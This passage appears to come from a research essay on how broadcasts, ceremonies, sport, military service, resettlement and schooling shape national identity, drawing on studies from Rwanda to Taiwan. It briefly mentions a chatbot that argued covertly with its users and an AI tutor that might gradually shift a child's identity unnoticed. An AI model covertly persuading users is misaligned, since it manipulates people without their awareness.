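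Straus surveyed more than 200 perpetrators, and most said radio was not the main reason they took part. By their account, local leaders and violent young men formed a core, then went from place to place recruiting others. RTLM may have convinced this small core, who then recruited the others face to face.

*Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, published by the American free-speech group FIRE, criticises the Rwandan study. It points out that Rwandans often gathered to listen where reception was good, so a village with a signal over a fifth of its land might have had far more than a fifth of its people listening. It also removes reception from the statistical model and finds that the predictions of violence hardly get worse. Neither objection refutes the estimate, because errors in measuring who listened would more often hide an effect than create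 one, and something responsible for a tenth of the violence may add very little to a forecast. But the article also notes that RTLM told killers where to find victims and read out the licence plates of people who were fleeing, so some of the station's effect may have come from giving directions rather than from changing anyone's feelings.

### The role of prior sympathies

By the later 1930s, Nazi radio was broadcasting much more propaganda against Jews. Adena and colleagues measured the response by counting anti-Semitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and deportations of Jews before 1942, which mostly followed denunciations by other Germans. They report that a signal one standard deviation stronger raised letters by 22 percent and deportations by 21 percent on average.

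The effect of radio differed sharply between towns. In German towns that had attacked their Jewish community during the Black Death in the fourteenth century, it was roughly three times the average. In towns that had a Jewish community at the time but did not attack it, a stronger signal reduced letters by 45 percent and deportations by 28 percent. Adena and colleagues suggest that people who knew the propaganda was false thought worse of the regime for broadcasting it, and that some may have become more willing to hide Jews.

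Because a massacre six centuries earlier is a questionable measure of what people thought in 1937, the researchers also used votes for a far-right party in 1924. Radio again had its largest effects where support for the party had been high, but where support had been lowest, it typically had no effect instead of backfiring. It is therefore more certain that prior sympathy mattered than that the propaganda backfired. Nazi-era schooling also worked best in districts with an anti-Semitic past.

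Serbia's public radio was meant for Serbs and had an official mission to strengthen their national identity, but in eastern Croatia it strengthened Croatian nationalism. Its signal crossed the border into villages that had seen heavy fighting between Serbs and Croats in the 1990s. DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012), in *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, checked reception with an ordinary radio in 139 of these villages and calculated it for 417. Of the residents they surveyed who said they could get Serbian radio, 78 percent listened at least occasionally, some apparently to hear singers from the Yugoslav era.

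Croatian villages with good reception of Serbian radio gave more votes to extreme Croatian nationalists in 2007 and were more likely to have anti-Serb graffiti in the centre. The persuasion rate was only 3 to 4 percent. Reception of Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no such effect. The moderate nationalist party lost votes where people could hear Serbian radio, so the broadcasts seem to have polarised voters rather than made everyone slightly more nationalist.

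DellaVigna and colleagues then played recordings to eighty ethnic Croatian students in the town of Vukovar. Some heard only Croatian stations, while others also heard either Serbian public radio or a more neutral private Serbian station. Both groups that heard Serbian radio became more hostile to Serbs, but not to Bosnians or Hungarians. The public station had the larger effect, so its hostile content mattered. The students' stated support for extreme parties rose, but too little to rule out chance.

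### Using radio to weaken ethnic identity

After the genocide, the new Rwandan government, led by Paul Kagame, tried to replace Hutu and Tutsi identities with a Rwandan one. It rewrote textbooks, required villagers to work together once a month, and made it dangerous to express ethnic hostility. It also used Radio Rwanda to broadcast its views. Outsiders found it hard to tell whether ethnic relations had improved or people were pretending out of fear.

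Blouin and Mukand (2019), in *Erasing Ethnicity?*, studied 438 people from 52 villages, about half of whom lived where Radio Rwanda was easy to receive. They could not legally ask about ethnicity, so they asked whether participants were eligible for a fund that supports only Tutsi survivors. To measure how much participants noticed ethnicity, an interviewer showed them photographs of four Hutu and four Tutsi men and read out a neutral remark about each, for example that he liked long walks. Participants later matched the remarks to the faces. People who think of others in ethnic terms tend to confuse one Hutu with another, or one Tutsi with another.

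On average, 86 percent of the mistakes stayed within an ethnic group, compared with about 42 percent if people had guessed. The share was 10 to 13 points lower in villages that received Radio Rwanda, so the broadcasts had made ethnicity less noticeable, though it was still very noticeable. People there were also about 16 points more likely to choose someone from the other group as a partner for a shared task.

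Participants also played a trust game with a stranger, starting with roughly a day's wage. Some knew their choices would be posted on a board for others to see, while the rest played confidentially. In the confidential game, people with Radio Rwanda offered partners from the other ethnic group 47 percent more than people without it, but offers within the same group did not differ. In villages without the station, public offers were over 25 percent higher than confidential ones, which suggests people there were partly acting for an audience. In villages with the station, the two were about equal.

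This is good evidence that the broadcasts changed more than what people were willing to show their neighbours. But the partner was present and an interviewer handled the money, so the game was not entirely private, and the government had approved the survey. The game also measured trust between ethnic groups rather than loyalty to Rwanda.

### Atatürk's visits

Leaders also tried to create national feeling by appearing in person. Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, toured the country while his government promoted a new national identity and a "pure" Turkish language with fewer Arabic and Persian words. *Charismatic Leaders and Nation Building* (Assouad, 2020) compares how naming changed in places he visited and places he did not. After a visit, parents became more likely to give their children first names in the new Turkish, and the effect lasted for years.

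These names are better evidence of national feeling than names that simply honour a ruler. A name is also a public and fairly permanent choice, though parents may have made it to please officials or help the child get ahead. Atatürk did not choose his destinations at random, so the comparison is valid only if visited and unvisited places followed similar trends before his visits. Besides including a speech, a visit brought a crowd together and gave Atatürk a chance to win over local notables, who spread the new identity after he left. Similarly, villagers in Rwanda learned of RTLM's message from militia members.

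### Persuasion, permission and common knowledge

The simplest explanation of these results is that the messages persuaded people. Germans who heard the government's case against Hitler in 1930 voted in secret, so they could act on it without anyone else's approval or participation. The Croatian students changed their answers after hearing a recording. Persuasion also explains why the same Nazi broadcasts could have opposite effects in different towns, since people judge a claim by what they already believe. If this explanation is right, a private conversation should work at least as well as a broadcast, because the speaker can answer objections. A chatbot that argued covertly with its users barely changed their views, but this may have been because it argued covertly rather than because the conversations were private.

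Another possibility is that broadcasts give people permission to act on feelings they already have. RTLM fits this well, since it told listeners that they could kill Tutsi and take their property without punishment, and some killers later said that loot had been a large part of the attraction. Permission can also explain why Nazi radio produced more denunciations in places with a long history of anti-Semitism. It cannot explain why denunciations fell elsewhere, or why Radio Rwanda made people more trusting, since Kagame's government was already encouraging trust between the groups throughout the country. On this account, a private conversation would affect only people who already wanted to act, and only if the speaker had the authority to promise that the police would not intervene, as an official might but a stranger would not.

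The remaining explanation is that a broadcast tells people what others now think. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose a hundred men would each join a militia if they expected fifty others to do so. Inviting each man privately may recruit no one, because none can tell whether the others have heard the invitation. Announcing it over a loudspeaker in the village square could recruit all hundred without changing what any of them wants. An earlier version of the Rwandan study, Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2012), contains a model in which radio increases violence partly by helping people coordinate in this way.

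The published study found some support for it. Militia violence jumped once a large part of a village could hear RTLM, rather than rising steadily with reception, though the estimates are imprecise. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck found similar evidence when she tested a radio soap opera about reconciliation on groups of Rwandans over a year. Listeners became more tolerant of dissent and more open to marriage between ethnic groups, but Paluck concluded that the programme had changed their sense of what was normal more than their personal beliefs.

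Adena and colleagues argue that coordination cannot explain why Nazi propaganda reduced denunciations in some towns, and they are probably right. The confidential trust game in Rwanda is weaker evidence than it looks, because people may have offered more because they expected the other group to return more, even if their own feelings had not changed. Such expectations are less able to explain the results of the photograph test, since people do not choose which faces they confuse.

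If broadcasts shape national feeling mainly by creating common knowledge, a private conversation should be a poor substitute. The speaker can say that millions of others agree, but the listener cannot see them. But privacy may matter less when everyone knows that everyone else is talking to the same source, just as a villager who heard RTLM alone at home still knew that the neighbours had radios.

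## Ceremonies, sport, military service and living together

People at a parade can see who else has come, unlike people listening to the radio at home. National holidays, football matches, military service and planned villages all give people a shared experience, often with a message attached. If the experience builds loyalty more than the message does, it will be hard to replace with conversation alone.

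### Why ceremonies might bind people

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim thought that gatherings create social bonds as well as express them. In *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912), he drew on reports about Aboriginal Australian clans, who spent much of the year scattered in small groups and then met for ceremonies. Singing and moving together excited them so much that each person felt a force acting from outside. Durkheim called this state collective effervescence. He argued that the force came from the group itself, though the participants attributed it to their sacred emblem. He saw no essential difference between Christians celebrating the life of Christ and citizens commemorating a great event in their nation's past. He thought every society must repeat its ceremonies because the feeling weakens after people go home.

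The political scientist Michael Chwe offered an explanation that relies less on emotion than Durkheim's. He argued that ceremonies, like broadcasts, create common knowledge. When a whole town salutes the flag, everyone present knows that the others accept the government's authority. If Chwe is right, a televised ceremony could work nearly as well without the excited crowd that Durkheim thought necessary, if viewers know how many others are watching.

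*The Invention of Tradition* (1983), edited by Eric Hobsbawm and the historian Terence Ranger, showed that many apparently ancient customs are recent. France made 14 July its national holiday only in 1880, and Hugh Trevor-Roper traced the modern Scottish kilt to an eighteenth-century English ironmaster. Hobsbawm argued that invented traditions teach values through repetition and imply a link to a suitable past. But he thought official inventions succeeded mainly where the public was ready for them. A government could order schoolchildren and civil servants to attend a new ceremony, but everyone else came only if it meant something to them.

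### Football and ethnic identity in Africa

When a national team plays, people from many ethnic groups follow the same match and want the same result. In *Correction to “Building Nations through Shared Experiences”*, Campante, Depetris-Chauvin and Durante (2024) updated their test, first published in 2020, of whether this changes how Africans see themselves. They used opinion surveys that happened to be under way when national teams played official matches, and compared people interviewed in the 15 days after a match with people in the same country interviewed in the 15 days before. The two groups should otherwise be similar.

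In the corrected data, which cover about 37,000 people, a victory reduced the share who put their ethnic group before the nation by 4.2 percentage points, or 29 percent. Trust in people from other ethnic groups rose by 14 points, or 30 percent. Respondents did not become detectably more hostile to foreign neighbours. Victories over traditional rivals had a larger effect, and friendly matches had none. When the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested, the findings on identity and trust fell slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

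The correction also made the difference between winning and drawing less clear. A draw brings a country little glory, so if draws work nearly as well as wins, following the match together may matter more than the boost to national prestige, but the estimate for draws is too imprecise to settle this. The surveys also cannot show whether the change lasted more than two weeks.

Evidence on violence covers a longer period. Campante and colleagues found that countries that narrowly qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations had about 8 percent fewer violent incidents over the next 25 weeks than countries that narrowly missed it. The reduction was about as large in the second half of that period as in the first, though the estimate for the second half is less certain. The reduction remained when they excluded the tournament weeks, so fighters staying at home to watch cannot explain it. Incidents that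 killed more than 25 people also became less frequent, which suggests that the drop was not just a result of journalists being too busy with football to report small clashes.

Six months of slightly less violence is a valuable result for a sporting event. But governments can't make their teams win, and these findings don't show that anyone became willing to sacrifice for the nation.

### Childhood and adult Fourths of July

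An annual holiday comes closer to Durkheim's idea of a repeated ceremony. Early American Independence Day celebrations featured militia drills, processions and readings of the Declaration of Independence. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, reformers reshaped the day around patriotic pageants and parades, and persuaded local officials to include plays and dances by children. Much of what later Americans considered a traditional Fourth of July was therefore fairly new.

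Families who take their children to parades probably differ from those who stay at home. To avoid this problem, Madestam and Yanagizawa-Drott (2011), in *Shaping the Nation*, used rain, which keeps people indoors and leads organisers to cancel events. They combined weather records with 25 national election surveys from 1954 to 2008 and compared people from the same county who had different numbers of dry Fourths of July as children. They had no attendance records, but newspapers reported more cancellations when it rained. Rain on 2, 3, 5 or 6 July had no effect on people's politics, which suggests that the holiday mattered rather than the summer weather.

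Each dry Fourth of July in childhood made a person 0.61 percentage points more likely to identify as a Republican at age 39, and 0.88 points more likely to vote in a presidential election at that age. Support for the Democrats showed no matching change. The effect on party identification came mainly from celebrations at ages 4 to 8, and the effect on turnout from those at ages 9 to 13. These effects are small. Having Republican parents was associated with a 44-point difference in Republican identification, about seventy times the effect of one dry holiday.

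The childhood effects were unusually durable. The effect on party identification grew by an estimated 2.5 percent a year, and the effect on turnout would take more than 45 years to halve. Among adults, a dry Fourth in the year of the survey raised Republican identification by 1.78 points, but half of that disappeared within 2.4 years. At that rate, the effect remaining after ten years would be

1.78 × (1/2)^(10/2.4) ≈ 0.1 percentage points

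The estimates of persistence depend on simplified assumptions about how experiences add up over a lifetime, so the exact rates are doubtful. The contrast between children and adults is more believable and fits the evidence that Nazi schooling affected the young more than their elders.

None of these outcomes measures national identity. Higher turnout may reflect a sense of duty to the country, and people who had more rain-free Fourths of July as children also favoured more defence spending. But they were also less supportive of government health insurance, which has little to do with patriotism. Madestam and Yanagizawa-Drott suggest that Republicans had become more closely associated with patriotic symbols. Republicans also attended the celebrations more often, so children may have picked up their neighbours' politics there. Under either explanation, celebrations of the whole nation helped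 one party, apparently without anyone planning it.

### A five-hour story in Puebla

The heritage tour in Puebla is the best test of whether a brief narrative can change identity, because the researchers could control who took part instead of relying on rain or football fixtures. Krause and colleagues registered a plan in which a computer would assign about 2,600 pupils aged 16 and 17 to either the tour or a normal school day. It would do so within each classroom, so that both groups had the same schools and teachers. The tour, for groups of 20 to 25 pupils, covered history from indigenous settlements through the war of independence and the revolution. It ended in underground tunnels that led out onto the battlefield where Mexican troops defeated a French army on 5 May 1862. Mason explains in *The Battle of Cinco de Mayo* that this victory did little to change the outcome of the war, but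 it became a powerful symbol of national unity, and celebrations began almost at once.

After the tour, more pupils identified with Mexican culture, called themselves indigenous and joined a cleaning club. The plan also lists several tests that come closer to measuring loyalty. Researchers would ask pupils whether they would enlist if Mexico were at war, and record whether they began applying for a military identity card or signed up as possible blood donors. They would also have pupils divide money with foreigners, to check for hostility towards them. To set the size of the trial, the researchers assumed that 73 percent of pupils would say they'd enlist, but only 18 percent would volunteer their time. Agreeing to fight in a hypothetical war is evidently much easier than cleaning a park. The trial also had only a 42 percent chance of detecting a 4-point rise in willingness to enlist, so a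 failure to find one would be weak evidence that it hadn't happened.

Two features of the trial call for some caution. The researchers say they uploaded their plan in September 2023, but they did not submit it until June 2024, after the first survey of pupils, which weakens the usual protection against choosing outcomes because they look good. The comparison group spent the day in class, so a guide's attention, a day out with friends and the walk onto the battlefield may have added to the effect of the story. Another group that heard the same script at school would show how much of the effect came from the words alone, which is the part that matters most for a chatbot.

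*Do Transitional Justice Museums Persuade* (2020) used an experiment to test the effects of a single visit to the Museum of Memory and Human Rights in Santiago, Chile, which documents the abuses of the Pinochet dictatorship. University students who visited became more supportive of democratic institutions and more likely to reject institutions associated with the repression, whatever their politics beforehand. Some of the effects lasted six months. But students' political attitudes can change in this way without their feeling any more Chilean.

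### Sending conscripts to another region

Soldiers salute a flag, but they also have to live with strangers. According to the contact hypothesis, which Allport set out in 1954, such contact can reduce prejudice if the groups have equal status, share goals, cooperate and have the support of those in authority. By contrast, the conflict hypothesis, associated with the sociologist Herbert Blumer, is that contact makes groups compete for limited resources and draws each group closer together against the other. A barracks probably meets Allport's conditions better than a classroom does, because everyone there wears the same uniform and obeys the same sergeant.

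From 1987 to 1991, Spain used a national lottery to decide where conscripts would serve. Each year officials drew one of 366 balls marked with dates. The date drawn, together with a man's birthday and home province, determined his posting for the next nine to twelve months. *Intergroup Contact and Nation Building* (Cáceres-Delpiano, De Moragas and colleagues, 2020) uses surveys from 2013 to 2017 to compare men whom the lottery sent to another region with men who served in their own. Both groups went through the same drills and ceremonies, so the comparison isolates the effect of being sent away.

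About twenty-five years later, men from Catalonia, the Basque Country, Galicia and Navarre who had served elsewhere were about 11 percentage points more likely to identify with Spain at least as strongly as with their region, and about 11 points less likely to vote for a regionalist party. Men from the rest of Spain, where Spanish identity was already strong, showed no such change. Women born in the same months, who did no military service, showed no effect either, so birth dates alone cannot explain the result. But only about 155 of the men came from the four regions, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

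A separate study by Manuel Bagues and Christopher Roth found much the same pattern. According to the research network J-PAL, serving away from home had no overall effect on national identity, but it strengthened attachment to Spain and national pride among men from regions with strong nationalist movements.

Friendships are more likely than better jobs to explain why these men felt more Spanish. Cáceres-Delpiano and colleagues found that men who had served elsewhere were 60 percent more likely to have someone from another region among their close contacts. These contacts may have been fellow soldiers or local civilians. Bagues and Roth, writing for VoxEU, found that later moves and economic opportunities explained little. The region where a man served, and how far its culture differed from his own, also made no clear difference.

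Friendship could also explain why a year or less of military service still had effects twenty-five years later, while the effects of celebrating the Fourth of July as an adult faded within a few years. A Basque man's old friend from Andalusia can keep reminding him that he likes other Spaniards, long after he has forgotten the drills. An AI system could encourage someone to make such a friend, but it could not itself be a friend from another region.

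Similar results come from Nigeria, where the government sends young graduates for a year of national service, often in another ethnic group's region. Oyebola Okunogbe studied former students of one university seven years after their service. In *Nation Building*, Rohner and Zhuravskaya report that contact strengthened national identity in both Nigeria and Spain without weakening local ties, although the fall in Spain's regionalist vote suggests that the balance between the two identities changed there. Rohner and Zhuravskaya recommend student exchanges on the same principle, citing Europe's Erasmus programme.

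### Many small groups or a few large ones

Unlike conscripts, who go home, settlers have to keep living with their new neighbours. Between 1979 and 1988, Indonesia's Transmigration programme moved about two million volunteers from the crowded islands of Java and Bali to new villages on the outer islands. Settlers did not choose the ethnic mix of their village, so Samuel Bazzi and colleagues could compare villages with different mixes.

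They distinguished two kinds of diversity. Fractionalisation is the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups. Polarisation is highest when the population divides into two equal halves. If s is each group's share of the population, and we ignore how different the groups are from one another, common formulas for the two are

F = 1 − Σs²

P = 4Σs²(1 − s)

A village split evenly between two groups has a fractionalisation of 0.5 and a polarisation of 1, while a village with ten equal groups has a fractionalisation of 0.9 and a polarisation of 0.36. The second village is more diverse but has no obvious pair of rival camps.

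Rohner and Zhuravskaya report that national identity grew with fractionalisation and declined with polarisation. Bazzi and colleagues measured national identity by whether people spoke Indonesian at home, married someone from another ethnic group, and gave their children names without an ethnic association. These choices affect daily life, so they are stronger evidence than answers to a question about identity.

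Group size helps explain the difference. In a village of ten equal groups, someone who speaks only their own group's language can talk to a tenth of their neighbours and may struggle to find a spouse within the group. Learning Indonesian lets them get to know everyone. In a village of two equal groups, each is large enough to have its own shops, friendships and marriages, and each has reason to fear that the other will dominate, which makes it easy for people to think in terms of "us" and "them".

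Practical advantage probably explains part of the effect. Indonesian was more useful where there were many groups, and the families who spoke it at home may simply have been mixed couples with no other common language. Gratitude for land and housing cannot explain why some villages integrated better, because the government gave both to settlers whatever the mix of their village. Contact between the groups also mattered. A lottery assigned houses within the villages, and where chance had left the groups living apart, diversity did less to strengthen national identity.

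Resettlement was one part of a much longer effort. In *How to Build a Diverse Nation*, Bazzi (2025) considers it alongside land reform, mass schooling and the creation of new local governments, and finds both promise and pitfalls.

### Tanzania's villages and the comparison with Kenya

Tanzania tried to bring people together on an even larger scale. Its first leader, Julius Nyerere, governed more than 120 ethnic groups across nearly a million square kilometres. Under a policy called Ujamaa, roughly "familyhood", his government first used schools, clean water and clinics to attract people to planned villages. At the end of 1969, it made moving compulsory. By the end of 1976, more than 80 percent of the rural population lived in registered villages. Elected village governments and state officials replaced the traditional chiefs. Schools taught in Swahili, and from fourth grade they gave pupils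 political education that put the nation above the tribe.

In *State Building in a Diverse Society*, Carlitz and colleagues compared people born from 1960 to 1971, who were young enough for these lessons, with people born from 1948 to 1959. In surveys from 2005 and 2008, where a district's resettlement was one standard deviation higher, the younger group's identification with the nation, relative to the older group's, was 0.23 standard deviations stronger. That is only about 5 points on a 100-point scale, but it had lasted more than two decades. Men in the younger group were also about 6 percentage points more likely to marry outside their ethnic group.

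Carlitz and colleagues credit the lessons rather than the mixed villages. Adults who moved to the same villages, and had the same neighbours and water, showed little change, as did children who attended school there after the political lessons had ended. The effect appeared only among those who went to primary school while Ujamaa was in force. Most people had moved less than 8 kilometres, so many may have kept some of their old neighbours. Resettlement still seems to have helped, since the lessons had more effect where more people had moved. The researchers suggest that breaking up old hierarchies left children more open to what the state taught. On this evidence, a message can have lasting effects, but this one came with years of schooling and a reorganisation of rural life, which no broadcaster could provide.

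The policy did not increase trust between ethnic groups in general. People exposed to it were more respectful of state authority, more accepting of one-party rule and less insistent on holding the government to account. By contrast, trust rose sharply among African football fans, though the surveys tracked the rise for only two weeks. Feeling part of the same nation is evidently different from trusting one's fellow citizens.

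In 2004 the economist Edward Miguel compared a Tanzanian district with a nearby, similarly diverse one in Kenya, where leaders had done much less to build a common identity. In the Kenyan district, more ethnically diverse communities provided fewer public goods such as schools and wells, as economists would expect when groups distrust one another. In the Tanzanian district, more diverse communities provided more. Miguel attributed the difference to nation-building.

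Two districts can differ in many other ways, including how their governments pay for schools. The later study found that Ujamaa affected national identity across 52 Tanzanian districts, which makes Miguel's explanation more plausible. But since Ujamaa did not make people trust other groups more, Tanzanians may have cooperated partly because they had learned to do what the state asked.

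## Why some nation-building failed or backfired

Tanzania's government got much of what it wanted from its villages and schools. Other governments made similar efforts but changed little or provoked a backlash, as happened on a small scale with the Swedish-only schools of Tornedalen. Larger failures elsewhere suggest that success depends a lot on people the state doesn't control, such as parents, churches and students.

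### The ban on German in American schools

Germans were the largest foreign-born group in the United States between 1880 and 1920, and other Americans praised them as patriotic and quick to assimilate. Many still sent their children to church schools that taught partly in German, and some public schools in Cincinnati and Indianapolis taught in German for half the day. Attitudes changed when the United States entered the First World War in 1917. Mobs attacked German-Americans, and Iowa forbade people to speak German on the telephone. Between 1917 and 1923, 23 states restricted foreign languages in elementary schools. In 1919, Ohio and Indiana passed laws that singled out German and also covered private schools.

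*Backlash* (Fouka 2016) tested whether these two bans made the children of German immigrants more American. The 1920 census listed 30,987 American-born sons of German parents in counties along the two states' borders with Michigan and Kentucky, which had no such laws. Fouka traced 14,593 of them to the census of 1930 or 1940, and compared men young enough to have been at school during the ban with older men, on both sides of the border.

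The bans backfired. Men who had attended school under the bans gave their children more distinctively German names, by roughly the difference between Ted and Adelbert. They were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry within their ethnic group. They were also 7 to 9 points less likely to volunteer for the army in the Second World War, a large drop given that only 13 percent of the younger men volunteered. *Backlash* (Fouka 2020), the published version, reports the same three effects.

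The volunteering figures matter most here, but they have weaknesses. The army's records cover only men who enlisted, so volunteers can be compared with conscripts but not with men who stayed at home. A man who expected to be drafted could also volunteer first to get more choice of unit. This war required German-Americans to fight their parents' country, so some may have held back out of sympathy for relatives rather than indifference to the United States. The marriage finding is the least secure of the three. Fouka reassigned the laws at random 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce such results, and only the marriage finding looked weaker.

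General hostility towards Germans, rather than the school laws, might have caused these effects. Fouka doubts this for two reasons. Michigan's campaign against German was as intense as Ohio's, and chance largely decided which state passed a ban. Hostility also peaked during and just after the war, so it should have affected the older men's marriages more. Hostility alone seems to have had the opposite effect. Fouka (2019) found in *How Do Immigrants Respond to Discrimination?* that German immigrants responded to it by taking more American-sounding names and applying for citizenship. Perhaps immigrants who feared their neighbours tried to please them, while parents whose children lost German lessons at school could teach them the language at home.

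Most language laws of the period did neither harm nor good. Research summarised by SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions, found that immigrant children in states with English-only laws were on average no more likely to speak English, stay in school or serve in the Second World War than immigrant children elsewhere. Immigrant children were becoming American quickly without the laws. An average across all immigrants can hide a backlash in one group, but it also suggests that the German case was unusual.

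### How families pass on an identity

The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier developed a model that can explain such a backlash. In its simplest form, the chance that a child acquires the parents' identity is

P = d + (1 − d)q

Here d is the parents' effort, measured as the chance that they pass their identity on directly. If they fail, with probability 1 − d, the child copies someone else at random. The share of those other people who have the same identity as the parents is q.

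Suppose that d is 0.5 and q is 0.2. The chance is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. A government campaign then halves q to 0.1, for example by replacing German-speaking teachers. If the parents kept their effort, d, at 0.5, the chance would fall to 0.55. But if they raise it to 0.6, the chance becomes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, which is higher than before the campaign. In this example, the campaign backfires if parents raise their effort above about 0.56.

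Parents have a reason to try harder when fewer people around them share their identity, because their effort makes a difference only if the child would otherwise have picked up another one. When nearly everyone the child meets is German, a German parent who makes little effort loses little. If q, the chance that the child would pick up the parents' identity without their effort, falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the gain from each unit of effort rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

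This incentive alone produces only a small backlash. Suppose that effort costs parents d²/2 and that V measures how much they care about passing on their identity. They will then choose d = V(1 − q), which makes the child's chance

P = q + V(1 − q)²

Parents who chose an effort d of 0.5 when q was 0.2 would raise it only to about 0.56, and the chance P would barely change, from 0.60 to 0.61. A small fall in q raises P only if d is already above 0.5. On these assumptions, a campaign backfires in families that were already working hard to preserve their identity and succeeds in the others. Raising effort to 0.6 would take something more, such as anger or outside help.

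Fouka suggests that the help came from other German families and from churches. Children whose parents resisted the ban met one another, which strengthened each family's efforts, and Lutheran churches could teach German culture in Sunday schools. In a 2023 presentation, *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash*, Fouka offers figures on church schools, Sunday-school pupils and German-language services as direct evidence that families replaced what the schools had dropped.

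Other results also fit the model. The effect on children's names was larger in counties with more Lutherans, the denomination most attached to German schooling, and in counties where Germans were a smaller share of the population. If anything, men with a German father and a non-German mother gave their children slightly less German names after the ban. But volunteering fell as much among these men as among those with two German parents, which is hard to explain if the backlash depended on a strongly German home.

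The model assumes that parents notice what is happening to their children. They could hardly miss a state law against their language, but they might not notice a gradual change in what an AI tutor tells a child who uses it alone.

It also treats children as passive. In a related model, Jean-Paul Carvalho, Mark Koyama and Cole Williams describe three ways groups resist schools that marginalise their culture. They can drop out, by leaving school early or never attending. They can tune out, by staying in school but finding an identity elsewhere, such as in the media or online groups. Or they can turn out, by acting together to change what the schools teach.

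### Repression in Alsace-Lorraine

The people of Alsace-Lorraine came under pressure from two nations in turn. After defeating France in 1871, Germany took most of Alsace and part of Lorraine. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck wanted only the areas where people spoke a German dialect, while his generals wanted as much land as possible. The French negotiator, Adolphe Thiers, got the border moved a little towards Germany in exchange for allowing a German victory parade in Paris. The resulting border cut through Lorraine rather arbitrarily, so people on either side had much the same history until then.

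The annexed area remained German for nearly fifty years and returned to France after the First World War. Germany denied its people full democratic representation and governed them under an emergency clause called the "dictatorship paragraph". France later set up a "Frenchness Commission" and restricted the local dialects. Tensions lasted until the 1950s.

Dehdari and Gehring (2018), in *The Origins of Common Identity*, compared municipalities near the old border. People on the formerly annexed side reported a stronger regional identity and subscribed more often to regional newspapers. In the referendums of 1992 and 2005, the yes vote was about 4 percentage points higher there. The results were similar when they compared only municipalities within 10 kilometres of the border, and when they left out places where people had historically spoken a German dialect. Records from 1789 show no sign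 that regional identity differed between the two sides before the annexation.

The two referendums are questionable measures of regional feeling because they were about European treaties. Dehdari and Gehring reason that the treaties would have given regions more autonomy, but families who had repeatedly changed country might have supported them out of a wish for peace in Europe. De Gaulle's 1969 proposal is a better test because it was about the regions themselves. Dehdari and Gehring (2019) used that vote in a later version of *The origins of common identity* and again found stronger regional identity in the formerly annexed area. Blanc and Kubo had found less support for the same proposal in places where the law of 1833 required a school. Schooling seems to have lowered support for the proposal and repression to have raised it, though both were meant to make people more alike.

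Repression strengthened people's attachment to their region in the annexed area, but they felt no less French than their neighbours. A nation can therefore provoke a clear backlash without losing its citizens' loyalty. The effect on regional attachment was strongest among the first two generations to grow up after the Second World War and weaker among later ones.

The study cannot fully separate the effects of repression from those of occupation or of changing country twice. But strong regionalist parties had appeared under the first German occupation, so the second change was not necessary to produce them. In a chapter of *La fabrique d'une nation* (2024), edited by Rohner and Zhuravskaya, Francesco Cinnirella and Ruth Maria Schüler conclude that Bismarck's attempt to Germanise Prussia's schools similarly strengthened the Polish minority's identity.

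### Religious and secular schooling in Turkey

Atatürk's republic put education under secular state control in the 1920s. Fouka counts this among the policies that provoked a backlash, citing research by Seyhun Orcan Sakalli and Tolga Benzer. Later evidence from Turkey shows that religious families can avoid secular schools, but that these schools can change those who attend.

Some families kept their daughters at home. Ramadan falls at a different time each year, and Kökkızıl (2022), in *Religious Devotion and Gender Equality*, found that when it coincided with primary school enrollment, fewer girls attended, even though the law required it. The women affected were later less likely to work and had more children. The state also kept some religious women away from the secular influence of universities by banning headscarves there until 2010. Demirel and Ghazarian (2026), in *Identity and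 Human Capital Investment*, point out that the ban had long limited religious women's access to higher education.

In the 1970s the state also opened many religious secondary schools, which competed with its own secular ones. *Preaching to the Future* (Benzer and Tukiainen, 2025) compares towns that got a religious school with towns that did not. A religious school made a town about 25 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the main Islamist youth organisation. It also raised the vote for Islamist parties by 1.93 percentage points, or 17 percent of their average share. The youth groups accounted for about half of this rise.

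The largest gains came where these groups held regular discussions of their ideology (*sohbet*). Branches that offered sports, cultural events or religious services brought the party no additional votes. Men who reached secondary-school age after the expansion were more religious and more active in Islamist politics later in life. Women, whom the youth groups did not admit, showed no comparable change. The schools supplied recruits, but much of the political conversion seems to have happened when friends talked outside class. The towns were not chosen at random, but the researchers got similar results when they compared only similar towns.

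*Does Secular Education Impact Religiosity, Electoral Participation and the Propensity to Vote* (2014) finds that women who received more schooling because of a secular education reform were less likely to call themselves religious or to wear a headscarf. Secular education's main weakness may therefore have been that it failed to reach the most religious families.

Turkish governments that promoted religion did not clearly succeed either. A pro-Islamist party came to power in 2002 and spent two decades trying to make the country more religious. In *Can the State Make you More Religious?*, Çokgezen found that belief in God, mosque attendance and trust in the clergy all declined between 2002 and 2018. The study had no comparison case, so religion might have declined even faster without the policy. But the government did not get the increase it wanted, even though it controlled the schools for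 most of a childhood.

### History lessons in Taiwan and Hong Kong

Taiwan's high schools used to teach the island's history as part of China's. In September 2006, under a president who favoured a separate Taiwanese identity, the regular high schools adopted a new curriculum. Students now studied only Taiwan in their first term and China in their second, and the textbooks treated China as a foreign country. The phrase "our nation" appeared 35 times in the old textbooks but only twice in the new ones, where it described Taiwan.

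Hong and Lyu's *Not Always a Panacea* used a 2013 survey that asked people to rate separately, from 0 to 10, how Taiwanese and how Chinese they felt. It compared students who started just before the curriculum changed with those who started just after, and accounted for broader trends using people outside the regular high schools, whose curriculum stayed the same. The new lessons raised Taiwanese identity by 0.47 standard deviations, as the government wanted, but they also raised Chinese identity by 0.39. Students became about 11 percentage points more likely to consider each of four historical events important, two Taiwanese and two Chinese.

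Only 59 of the 327 people in this comparison had used the new curriculum, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. A larger set of surveys confirms that the students became more likely to call themselves both Taiwanese and Chinese. Hong and Lyu ran 1,000 simulations that assigned the curriculum at random, and less than 1.4 percent of them produced an effect on Chinese identity as large as the real one.

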